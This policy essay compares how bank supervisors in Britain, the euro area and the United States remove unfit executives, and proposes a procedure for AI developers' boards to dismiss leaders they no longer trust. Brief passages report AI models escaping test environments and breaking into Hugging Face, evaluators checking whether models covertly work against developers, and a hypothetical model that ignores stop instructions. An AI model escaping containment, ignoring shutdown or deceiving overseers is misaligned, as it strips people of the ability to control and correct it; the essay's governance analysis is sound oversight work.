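Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, nobody may become chief executive of a British bank without regulators' approval. The regulators must be satisfied that the candidate is "fit and proper" for that particular job. They consider the candidate's honesty and reputation, competence, and personal finances.

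Section 63 of the Act lets a regulator withdraw its approval if it considers that the person is no longer fit and proper. Section 56 goes further and allows a prohibition order, which can bar an unfit person from jobs throughout the financial industry. The procedure is similar for both:

1. The regulator sends the manager a warning notice that sets out its reasons.
2. The manager can see the evidence and reply.
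3. If the reply does not change the regulator's mind, it issues a decision notice.
4. The manager has 28 days to refer the case to the Upper Tribunal, whose judges are independent of the regulator and hear the evidence afresh.

The decision normally takes effect only after the tribunal has ruled, so a chief executive could stay in office during the dispute, as Lisa Cook did at the Federal Reserve. But the bank's board would have to be willing to keep someone its regulator had called unfit.

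### Jes Staley at Barclays

Jes Staley became chief executive of Barclays, a large British bank, in December 2015. In 2018 regulators fined him £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, but they did not find him unfit and he kept his job.

In 2019 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of Britain's two main bank regulators, asked Barclays about Staley's relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Barclays replied, in a letter Staley had approved, that the two men had not been close and had last been in contact well before Staley joined the bank. But Staley had described Epstein in emails as one of his most cherished friends, and they had been in touch in the days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment.

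Regulators were already investigating in February 2020 when Barclays' board declared its full confidence in Staley. On 29 October 2021 the regulators gave him and the bank their preliminary conclusions. Barclays announced his departure on 1 November. C. S. Venkatakrishnan, whom the board had chosen as preferred successor more than a year earlier, took over immediately.

The formal process took much longer. In October 2023 the FCA announced its decision to ban Staley from senior jobs in finance and fine him £1.8 million. He challenged the decision, and in June 2025 the Upper Tribunal upheld the ban but cut the fine to £1.1 million. Even if the tribunal had ruled for him, he would have been out of his job for more than three and a half years by then.

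The Staley case, like Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, depended on whether overseers could rely on what a chief executive told them. The FCA had two statements in one letter and emails that contradicted them, whereas OpenAI's directors had a collection of smaller incidents. Barclays also had a successor ready, and the ban prevented Staley from returning.

### The euro area: unfit managers and failing banks

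The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the euro area's largest banks. EU law requires the members of a bank's management body to have a good reputation and enough knowledge, skill and experience at all times, so the ECB can reassess a member when new facts emerge. It can remove a member who no longer meets the requirements, after giving them a chance to comment. The member can ask an internal ECB board to review the decision and can challenge it in the EU's courts.

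Supervisors can also remove managers because their bank is in trouble. Article 28 of the European Union's *Directive 2014/59/EU* (2014), the Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive, covers banks whose finances have deteriorated significantly or that have seriously broken the rules. If milder measures under Article 27 are not enough, the supervisor can require the bank to remove some or all of its senior managers. The European Banking Authority explains that Article 28 assumes the senior management as a whole is unfit to solve the bank's problems. A manager can therefore lose their job without having personally done anything wrong.

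Supervisors have seldom used these early powers. The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2014/59/EU* (2026) attributes this to uncertainty about when they applied and to their overlap with other powers. It rewrites both articles, but member states still have to put the changes into national law. A supervisor will be able to require removal if it finds that a bank's systems, capital and cash do not ensure sound management of its risks, and that other remedies would not be enough. It won't have to try those remedies first, but it must choose a proportionate measure and approve the new managers.

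The supervisor can also appoint a temporary administrator for up to a year and, in exceptional cases, extend the appointment once. The administrator either replaces the management or works beside it, in which case the supervisor can require managers to get the administrator's consent for certain decisions. OpenAI's directors did not have this option in 2023.

### The American three-part test

American bank regulators can remove managers under a federal statute, 12 U.S.C. 1818(e). Lin (2023), a law professor who testified to the US Senate about the power, explains that a regulator must prove three things:

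- **Misconduct:** the person broke a law or an order, took part in an "unsafe or unsound" practice, or breached a duty to the bank.
- **Effect:** the bank suffered damage or probably will, its depositors' interests suffered or could suffer, or the person benefited.
- **Culpability:** the person was dishonest, or showed a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety.

The regulator sends a notice of its charges, and the manager can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. The regulator makes the final decision, and can suspend the manager until then if the bank or its depositors need protection. A manager who loses can go to a federal appeals court, as Lawrence Seidman did in *Seidman v. Office of Thrift Supervision* (1994) after a regulator sanctioned him over a loan transaction at a savings bank.

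This test is closer to requiring proven fault than the British one. Suppose a similar law applied to Larkfield, the invented AI developer whose chief executive twice overruled the safety committee and told the board months later. A regulator could argue that releasing the models was an unsafe practice, and that the second release and the late report showed continuing disregard. But nothing has gone wrong yet, so the regulator would struggle to show that the company would probably suffer damage. Its case would be much easier if the law protected the public as it protects depositors, because it would then have to show only that the public *could* suffer.

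American regulators can use their removal power against a bank's controlling stockholders as well as its directors and officers, according to the FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits. Someone under a removal order may not vote for directors without the regulator's permission. A comparable law for AI developers could stop Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk, if removed, from using his voting control to elect directors who would reinstate him.

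| Power | What the supervisor must find | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|
| UK: withdrawal of approval or prohibition | The person is not fit and proper | Upper Tribunal |
| Euro area: reassessment of fitness | The person no longer meets the legal requirements | Internal review board and EU courts |
| EU: early intervention, 2026 version | The bank does not manage its risks soundly, and other remedies are not enough | Courts |
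| US: removal under 1818(e) | Misconduct, effect and culpability | Federal appeals court |

### How often American regulators use the power

The US Federal Reserve rarely removes anyone who is still in their job. Lin and Menand (2022), in *The Banker Removal Power*, collected its removal orders from 1989 to 2019 and found an average of 7.2 a year. In 91% of cases, the person no longer worked at a bank, and the order only prevented a return. The Federal Reserve therefore removed roughly 20 people from their jobs in 31 years.

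The case of Roslyn Terry, a bank teller, was typical. SunTrust Bank dismissed her for stealing $21,200, and the Federal Reserve then banned her from banking. Only three of the Federal Reserve's actions concerned poor oversight or reckless management, and two of those involved supervisors of the same rogue trader. The Federal Reserve removed no senior executives of major American banks, even after the 2008 financial crisis. Another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, did ban John Stumpf, a former chief executive of Wells Fargo, in 2020, but he had retired more than three years earlier.

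Between 1989 and 1993, more than three-quarters of the Federal Reserve's domestic orders under this power were against presidents, chief executives, chairs and other directors. Later orders were more often against lower-ranking staff, perhaps partly because banks merged and grew. In a large bank, it is harder to connect a chief executive personally to an unsafe practice several levels below. The leading AI developers are also large companies, so a regulator that had to prove personal misconduct could face the same difficulty.

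Congress can change the test for removal. In 1966 it limited removal to cases involving dishonesty, but it dropped that limit in 1978 and widened the power again in 1989, after hundreds of banks had failed.

### When a private word is enough

Supervisors also influence banks without issuing formal orders. Lin and Menand argue that Congress gave the Federal Reserve the removal power in 1933 partly so that bankers would follow its informal instructions. Much of the communication between supervisors and banks is confidential, so nobody can count the executives who left because a supervisor wanted them to.

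One such departure did become public. In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay £290 million to British and American authorities because its staff had tried to manipulate Libor, an interest rate that affected loans around the world. Regulators had made no personal finding against the chief executive, Bob Diamond. On the evening of 2 July, Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, told Barclays' chair, Marcus Agius, and another director, Michael Rake, that Diamond no longer had the support of his regulators. Diamond resigned the next morning.

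King had no legal power to dismiss Diamond. The Bank of England did not even supervise Barclays at the time; the Financial Services Authority did. But a bank needs its regulators' cooperation almost every day, so the directors could hardly ignore the message.

Diamond's departure was an almost pure case of removal for lost confidence, and it took less than a day. He had none of the protections in the British statute. King gave him no written reasons, and there was no decision he could challenge before a tribunal. If King had been wrong or politically motivated, Diamond would have had no obvious remedy.

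### What AI laws can reach

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the strongest formal powers. The Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and the Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model and require its developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that follow the voluntary code accompanying the Act decide which of their managers and directors are responsible for severe risks, but the Commission cannot remove those people if they do the job badly.

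California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report certain incidents. The state attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act places a new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. The office will have no power to judge whether AI executives are fit for their jobs, even though it will work alongside officials who know how to judge this for bankers.

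Two bills in Congress would also give officials power over models. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, according to POLITICO's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

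The FRONTIER Act's procedure resembles banking law. A first order would last up to 45 days, and the developer could ask for a hearing where the secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would need written reasons, could be challenged in court, and would last up to 90 days unless the secretary renewed it on new findings. Anyone, including a chief executive, who wilfully broke an order or directed others to break it could go to prison for up to ten years, but only after a criminal trial.

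| Law or power | Strongest measure | Can it remove a leader? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Withdrawal of a model; fines | No |
| California's SB 53 | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Penalties of up to $3 million | No |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Suspension of access to a model | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Suspension of a model; fines; prison for wilful breach | No |

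American securities law allows action against individual leaders who mislead investors. In September 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued Elon Musk over his posts about taking the carmaker Tesla private, and asked a court to bar him from running any listed company. He settled within days, paid $20 million and gave up the chair of Tesla's board for three years, but stayed chief executive. The commission could bring a similar case against the leader of a listed AI developer who lied to investors about safety, but it would have to go to court, and it could do nothing about a leader who took dangerous risks openly.

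### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order to set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine the most advanced models before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Just Security, an online law journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without statutory authority.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company switched off both models for everyone. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) calls this the government's most significant step until then to restrict access to advanced AI.

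Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It said the method exposed only minor software flaws, which other companies' models could also find. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities and said it had damaged the government's trust.

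Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day. By then OpenAI had limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

The official's explanation was close to a statement of lost confidence, since it concerned both the company's behavior and the model's capabilities. Yet the government acted against the models, and Dario Amodei remained chief executive throughout. The government had no procedure for deciding whether he was fit to run the company, although it could cut off access to Anthropic's best products within hours.

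Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. British regulators would have had to give Staley written reasons and a chance to reply before banning him, whereas Anthropic says the order it received late on a Friday afternoon came with no specific reasons.

### The case for a fitness test

A fitness test would let a supervisor represent the public in decisions that directors and shareholders now make alone. Lin and Menand argue that bank shareholders benefit from risky decisions because the government covers part of the losses when a bank fails, so better corporate governance cannot solve the problem. They also argue that detailed rules are always incomplete and tend to address past mistakes. A supervisor who can remove managers for unsound practices can respond to dangers that the rule-writers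 did not foresee.

Much of this applies to AI developers, whose decisions can harm people who own no shares. AI also changes faster than banking, so rules become outdated sooner. But governments have a stronger claim over banks, which depend on public licences and deposit insurance. An AI developer has neither, so a legislature would first have to create a licence or approval that a regulator could withdraw.

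Bank supervision shows that a system for removing leaders can work without a trial before each removal. Staley left within days of the preliminary conclusions, and the tribunal tested the evidence later. A supervisor also doesn't depend on the company's profits or its staff's goodwill the way OpenAI's directors did in 2023. Employees could still threaten to follow a banned leader to a competitor, but an industry-wide ban would prevent the leader from taking a senior job there.

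### The case against

A government could use the power to punish its critics. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June order was part of a long feud over Anthropic's attempt to restrict military uses of its models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organisation, also warns about retaliation in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, though it accepts that the order may have been legitimate. It gives the hypothetical example of a president who holds back one company's model but approves a competitor's because his family has invested in the competitor. With a fitness test, the president could also try to have the chief executive of the first company removed.

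Secrecy would make this harder to detect. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that in October the government had still not published its framework for examining models. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes federal AI policy as a series of interventions, without clear rules, in individual companies.

Banking law limits political abuse by requiring written reasons and independent review, and the FRONTIER Act would place similar limits on orders against AI models. But an American AI supervisor would probably be less independent than the Federal Reserve, because after the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, a president could probably dismiss the agency's head without cause. The president could then press the agency to remove a leader or to protect a favoured one. Trump publicly called for Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia the day before its board reinstated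 him.

Regulators would also struggle to find enough experts. Many of the people best able to judge advanced models work for the companies that build them, or hope to. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by licensing private organisations, which must be independent of the AI industry, to assess the largest developers. These organisations might be able to tell a regulator whether a company's safeguards work, but deciding whether its chief executive should lose the job takes a different skill.

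The hardest problem is agreeing on what makes an AI leader unfit. Bank supervisors can start with measures such as capital and bad loans, yet even they seldom used Europe's early intervention powers because the conditions were unclear. The FRONTIER Act defines acceptable safety as enough protection for an AI model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two careful officials could disagree completely about that balance, and therefore about whether releasing a model was reckless.

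Honesty is easier to judge than competence. The FCA could compare a letter with Staley's emails without having to decide whether he was a good banker. An AI supervisor could compare what a chief executive reported about a safety test with the test records. The supervisor would then catch a leader who claimed three safety approvals when there had been only one, but not a leader who described the dangers accurately and released the model anyway.

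## Designing a confidence procedure for an AI developer

A confidence procedure is a set of written rules for dismissing a leader whom overseers no longer trust. A developer can write these rules in advance into its charter, bylaws, and contracts with staff and suppliers. The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic can already dismiss a chief executive without giving a reason, so the rules need to provide what OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023, such as first-hand evidence and a successor who wanted the job.

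Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, accepts that Anthropic's trust largely shields directors from the stock market, but argues that a company also has to choose its principles, apply them openly and monitor its own failures. He thinks Anthropic is weakest at monitoring. He notes that in corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022, insiders knew what was wrong well before outsiders did. Directors and trustees who don't work at the company are in much the same position as outsiders unless someone inside tells them about problems.

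### Information that does not come from the leader

In 2024 OpenAI announced that the company's leadership would brief its Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations of major models. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that it had formally requested a delay twice and met no resistance. But its members work part-time, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them oversee the company. It is also unclear whether the committee knew that OpenAI's models had escaped from test environments before the Hugging Face break-in.

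Sometimes the leader may not know either. On 27 June OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity by its models to a cybersecurity test, but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the July break-in, the company took a week to realise that its models were responsible. During that week, an honest chief executive could have assured the board that nothing was wrong.

Overseers therefore need sources of their own, and in late 2026 both companies let in outsiders who could become such sources.

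### Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that AI developers give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun work on these terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's six evaluators have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions.

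On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

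OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four evaluators.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run in the first phase |
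| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell well short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal chat and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Even Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

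Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's promise.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges makes the more basic objection that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. Both points are fair, and they show why Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is too generous. But evaluators don't need authority of their own if they report to someone who has it.

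METR could be far more useful to Anthropic's trustees than to the public if it could show them the evidence it had to redact, since the trustees have no reason to pass it to a competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI have not made clear whether their evaluators can take such evidence straight to Anthropic's trustees or the OpenAI Foundation's directors.

The evaluators also mostly study models, whereas overseers who have lost confidence in a leader doubt a person. METR might discover that a model had failed a test without learning that the chief executive had told the board it passed. Evaluators could catch a misleading report only if the overseers showed it to them. A confidence procedure should therefore let overseers commission their own checks, choose the evaluator and receive the full results without the leader present. This would expose secrets to more people, so the overseers would need secure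 ways of handling them and a duty to keep them confidential.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Employees are the other source, but talking to outsiders can be risky for them. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's own inquiry. Forlini (2026) sets out what each side says in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

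Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

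OpenAI says an investigation found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its rules on sensitive information. It denies that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. It has not published details, but said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may have good evidence that it cannot publish without exposing other employees or confidential material. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR. Less than six weeks later, OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR, though with narrow access.

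The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among others, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). So their concerns reached people who can halt a release and who also sit on the board that can replace OpenAI's directors. But the letter came after the three had lost their jobs and their access to evidence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, has said the company told him it fired him rather than warning him because of a memo about its security that he had shared with directors. OpenAI's official reason was that he had leaked information.

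In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2024 letter reproduced by VentureBeat, current and former employees of AI companies asked for an anonymous way to raise risks with a company's board, regulators and independent experts. An AI developer could go further and agree not to dismiss anyone who has reported a concern to the overseers until the overseers have read the dismissal file. Some employees might then report a trivial concern to protect themselves, so the overseers should have a short deadline to read the file and no power to block an ordinary dismissal.

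### Who votes

The leader should not vote, and neither should the leader's relatives or subordinates. At Anthropic this rule would exclude Dario and Daniela Amodei and leave five of the seven directors. Three votes would then be enough to dismiss a chief executive, so the trust's four directors could still do it if one of them disagreed or one of their seats was empty. A Delaware board can arrange this by giving the decision to a committee of its independent members.

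Such a rule also excludes the people who know the company best. Under it, Ilya Sutskever could not have voted to dismiss Altman, although he had written the memo against him. He could still have given evidence, and the votes of the three independent directors would have been enough to dismiss Altman.

Perhaps employees should vote in a secret ballot that does not bind the directors. This would give directors a better estimate of the leader's support than a public letter like the one OpenAI's staff signed in 2023, and might show that a threatened walkout had less support than it seemed to. But it could also show that the staff overwhelmingly supported the leader, which would make a dismissal harder to defend. Employees who own shares also have a financial reason to keep a leader who makes the company more valuable, even if they think the leader is careless.

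### What starts a vote

Any two eligible directors should be able to demand a vote. Some events should also start one automatically, so that no director has to be the first to accuse the leader:

- The leader overrules the company's safety specialists twice within a year.
- An important statement that the leader made to the overseers turns out to be false.
- The company withholds evidence that it had agreed to give an outside evaluator.
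- The company dismisses someone who had reported a concern to the overseers, without showing them the file.

All four concern conduct. People disagree about when a model has become too dangerous, so that would be hard to use as the trigger for a vote, even though it would be simpler in principle. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method of measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagreed about an early-warning threshold, which METR thought the models had plausibly crossed. It would be absurd to dismiss a chief executive over that difference, though the trustees might reasonably ask about it.

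A leader could avoid the first trigger by persuading the safety specialists never to object formally, so two directors should also be able to call a vote on their own judgement. To stop them from calling one every month, the rules could limit each director to calling one unsuccessful vote a year.

### The majority

A majority of all eligible directors should decide whether to remove the leader. If five are eligible, three can do so whether or not the others attend. A four-fifths requirement would let a leader survive with only two allies among the five, and it is usually easier to keep two people loyal than three.

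A dismissal by three votes to two is fragile, because supporters of the old leader have to change only one director's mind. The rules could require four of the five directors to agree to reinstate a leader within a year of the dismissal. Even this wouldn't guarantee that the dismissal lasts, since Nvidia's directors reinstated Jensen Huang unanimously. A higher threshold would also make it harder to correct a mistake, so it should not apply if the evidence behind the dismissal turns out to be false.

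### Delay or immediate suspension

A leader should see the evidence and have a chance to answer it, both out of fairness and because the answer might be sound. But a leader with notice can use the time to lobby employees, delete messages or rush out the release that worried the overseers.

Suspending the leader at once would prevent some of this, but employees and investors would probably treat a suspension as a dismissal and start campaigning immediately. Altman was back within four days and Huang within 11, so a two-week suspension could give a campaign time to succeed before the directors made a final decision.

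A narrower measure seems better. Once a vote is due, the leader would temporarily lose the power to release the disputed model, dismiss witnesses or delete records, but would otherwise keep running the company. The hearing should follow within about a week. The leader could still do a lot of persuading in that time, but the overseers could use it to check their evidence. If the leader threatens to destroy evidence or sabotage the company, the overseers need to suspend the leader fully, despite the drawbacks.

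### A named successor

A company could adopt a weaker form of Germany's constructive vote by requiring a named interim chief executive. The directors would choose the person each year, get their written agreement to serve for at least six months, and check every few months that they were still willing. OpenAI's board gave Mira Murati one evening to consider the role before it removed Sam Altman in 2023.

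The successor would probably be one of the leader's deputies. If the leader found out who it was, the deputy might lose influence or their job. The directors could keep the name secret, but then employees would have no time to get used to the successor and might not support them. The directors could instead publicly name the same two or three deputies for every kind of emergency, including illness, so that being on the list is not a sign of disloyalty.

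The rule should still allow a dismissal if every candidate refuses the job. Otherwise leaders could become irremovable just by surrounding themselves with loyal deputies. After such a dismissal, an independent director could run the company for a few weeks, though this would be a poor substitute for someone the engineers respect.

### Who can override the result

Someone must be able to stop overseers who act foolishly or corruptly, as Fried and Reiter argue. But if the leader's friends and employees hold that power, as may now be true at Anthropic, they can use it to reinstate the leader.

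One solution is to let shareholders replace the overseers but not reverse decisions the overseers have already made. A shareholder vote to change the trust's or foundation's powers would take effect after six months, and the dismissed leader's shares would not count in that vote. By then a successor would have had time to hire people and show results. However, six months is a long time in AI development, and if the overseers had dismissed an excellent leader for no good reason, the company might fall far behind before anyone could correct the error.

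An independent panel could reduce that risk by reviewing the dismissal within 30 days. It would reverse the decision only for bad faith or a hidden conflict of interest, and would not judge whether the directors were right to lose confidence. German courts conduct a similarly limited review after shareholders vote against a manager.

In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who studies unequal voting rights, discuss the similar problem of how to make a commitment to safety last when it seriously conflicts with profit. One possible answer is an override that takes effect slowly, because investors would have to wait until the immediate panic has passed.

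### Protection for the overseers

Directors who remember what happened to OpenAI's board in 2023 may be reluctant to vote against a chief executive. For a year after a confidence vote, overseers should therefore be removable only for cause, whichever way they voted. The company should also cover their legal costs and be barred from making their resignation part of a deal to reinstate the leader.

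In a Delaware company, this generally means giving directors staggered terms or letting a protected class of shares elect them. Overseers could still resign under pressure, which no rule can fully prevent.

Protected overseers may still be incompetent or timid. A board that ignored every warning and voted to keep a reckless leader would get the same protection. Limiting the protection to one year in any three would give shareholders or trustees a chance to replace such a board.

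### Contracts that do not depend on one person

A developer can sign ordinary contracts beforehand to reduce the kind of financial pressure that helped to bring Altman back in 2023.

Employees' shares should keep vesting (gradually becoming fully theirs) on the same terms after a change of leader. Any planned share sale should go ahead unless an independent bank advises that nobody will buy. A buyer may still offer a lower price, so the company could set aside money to make up part of the difference for staff who stay. It should not use shares to silence anyone. OpenAI staff complained in 2024 that the company had asked employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, with their shares at stake, as FinGaz's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reports. OpenAI later said it would release former employees from those agreements.

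Investors and computing suppliers should agree not to withhold money or capacity over a change of chief executive. This matters a great deal at Anthropic, which, according to Mowshowitz, has $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in computing commitments. Suppliers could also promise not to recruit the developer's staff as a group during a leadership dispute, though competition law restricts such agreements, and individual employees must remain free to leave.

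Investors who are paying for a famous founder may refuse these terms or demand cheaper shares in return. A developer with several eager investors can insist on the terms, while one that is short of cash probably can't. The best time to negotiate is therefore when the company is doing well and nobody expects to use them.

### A simple decision rule

The following formula is only an illustration, and no company is known to use it. Let *p* be the chance that the leader is unsafe, *L* the harm that a lasting removal would avoid if so, and *C* the cost of losing a good leader. Let *r* be the chance that someone reverses the removal, and *D* the damage if that happens. The overseers should remove the leader if

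(1 − *r*)[*pL* − (1 − *p*)*C*] − *rD* > 0.

The part in square brackets is the overseers' expected benefit if nobody reverses the removal. If somebody does, they incur *D* instead.

Suppose that *L* is 10, *C* is 2 and *D* is 2, in whatever units the overseers choose, and that they see a 30% chance that the leader is unsafe. The bracket is then 3 − 1.4 = 1.6. Rearranging the formula also gives the value of *p* above which removal is worthwhile:

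*p* > [*C* + *rD* / (1 − *r*)] / (*L* + *C*).

| Chance of reversal | Value of removing, if *p* is 30% | Chance of an unsafe leader needed to justify removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6 | 17% |
| 20% | 0.88 | 21% |
| 44% | About 0 | 30% |
| 60% | −0.56 | 42% |
| 80% | −1.28 | 83% |

A board that expects its decision to be reversed needs far stronger evidence to remove a leader than one whose decision will stand. If the chance of reversal is 80%, the overseers would have to be almost certain before acting, which is close to requiring proof. A weak board may therefore be acting sensibly when it keeps a leader it distrusts.

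The numbers are guesses, and the formula leaves out some things. Strong evidence raises *p* and probably also lowers *r*, because employees find the decision easier to accept. A removal can do some good even if it is reversed, as at OpenAI, where the board kept a separate chair after Altman returned. The overseers might do better to halt one release than to dismiss anyone.

### Larkfield under the procedure

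Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer whose chief executive twice overruled the safety committee, has seven directors: the chief executive, the finance chief and five outsiders. It has adopted the rules above, and the head of its safety committee must tell the outside directors about every override within two days.

1. **Day 1.** The chief executive overrules the committee for the second time. This triggers a confidence vote and freezes the release of the model that sometimes ignores an instruction to stop.
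2. **Day 2.** The outside directors hire an evaluator and hand over everything the chief executive has told them about both models.
3. **Day 5.** The evaluator confirms the fault. It also finds a message in which the chief executive asked a colleague to leave the first override out of the board's papers.
4. **Day 6.** The chief executive receives the evidence and replies that a competitor was about to release a similar model, that company policy allowed both overrides, and that the message was meant only to keep the papers short.
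5. **Day 8.** The five outside directors vote four to one for dismissal. The head of engineering, who agreed in January to serve if needed, takes over that afternoon.
6. **Day 8, an hour later.** Larkfield publishes its reasons, including the message, and confirms that staff shares and computing contracts are unaffected.

The directors initially put the chance that the chief executive was unsafe at 30%. Suppose they think such a message is four times as likely from an unsafe leader as from a safe one. The odds that the chief executive is unsafe then rise from 3:7 to 12:7, a probability of about 63%. If the new rules cut the chance of reversal to 30%, removal is worth about 3.3 under the formula.

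The evidence could also have favoured the chief executive. If the evaluator had found a prompt, complete report that an assistant forgot to forward, the directors might have thought this half as likely under an unsafe leader as under a safe one. The probability that the leader was unsafe would then have fallen to about 18%, and removal would have been worth about −0.5. The directors could have kept the chief executive and still held back the faulty model until engineers repaired it.

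Larkfield's procedure worked in this example because the head of the safety committee passed on the news and a respected deputy accepted the job. A company whose safety committee was afraid of the chief executive might have gone through the same steps and learned nothing.

### Capture

If three overseers can dismiss a chief executive, outsiders have more reason to try to influence them. Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) argues that the American security establishment already has a seat at Anthropic, because one of its four trustees runs a national security think tank. His job is not evidence that he takes instructions from anyone, but a government that wanted to replace an uncooperative leader would find it easier to pressure a few overseers than thousands of shareholders.

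A developer can make its overseers harder to capture by having different bodies appoint them, publishing each overseer's vote, and requiring them to disclose contacts with governments, competitors and large investors. These measures would not stop a determined government, which has other ways to pressure a company anyway. The existing arrangements are also open to capture by the leader, who sees the directors regularly and controls much of what they hear. A confidence procedure replaces some of that risk with the risk of capture by outsiders. Whether this is an improvement depends on how independent the overseers are to begin with.

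### Hidden bad news

A leader who can be removed over bad news has a reason to hide that news. Gadinis observes that companies and their leaders often hide failures even without such a threat.

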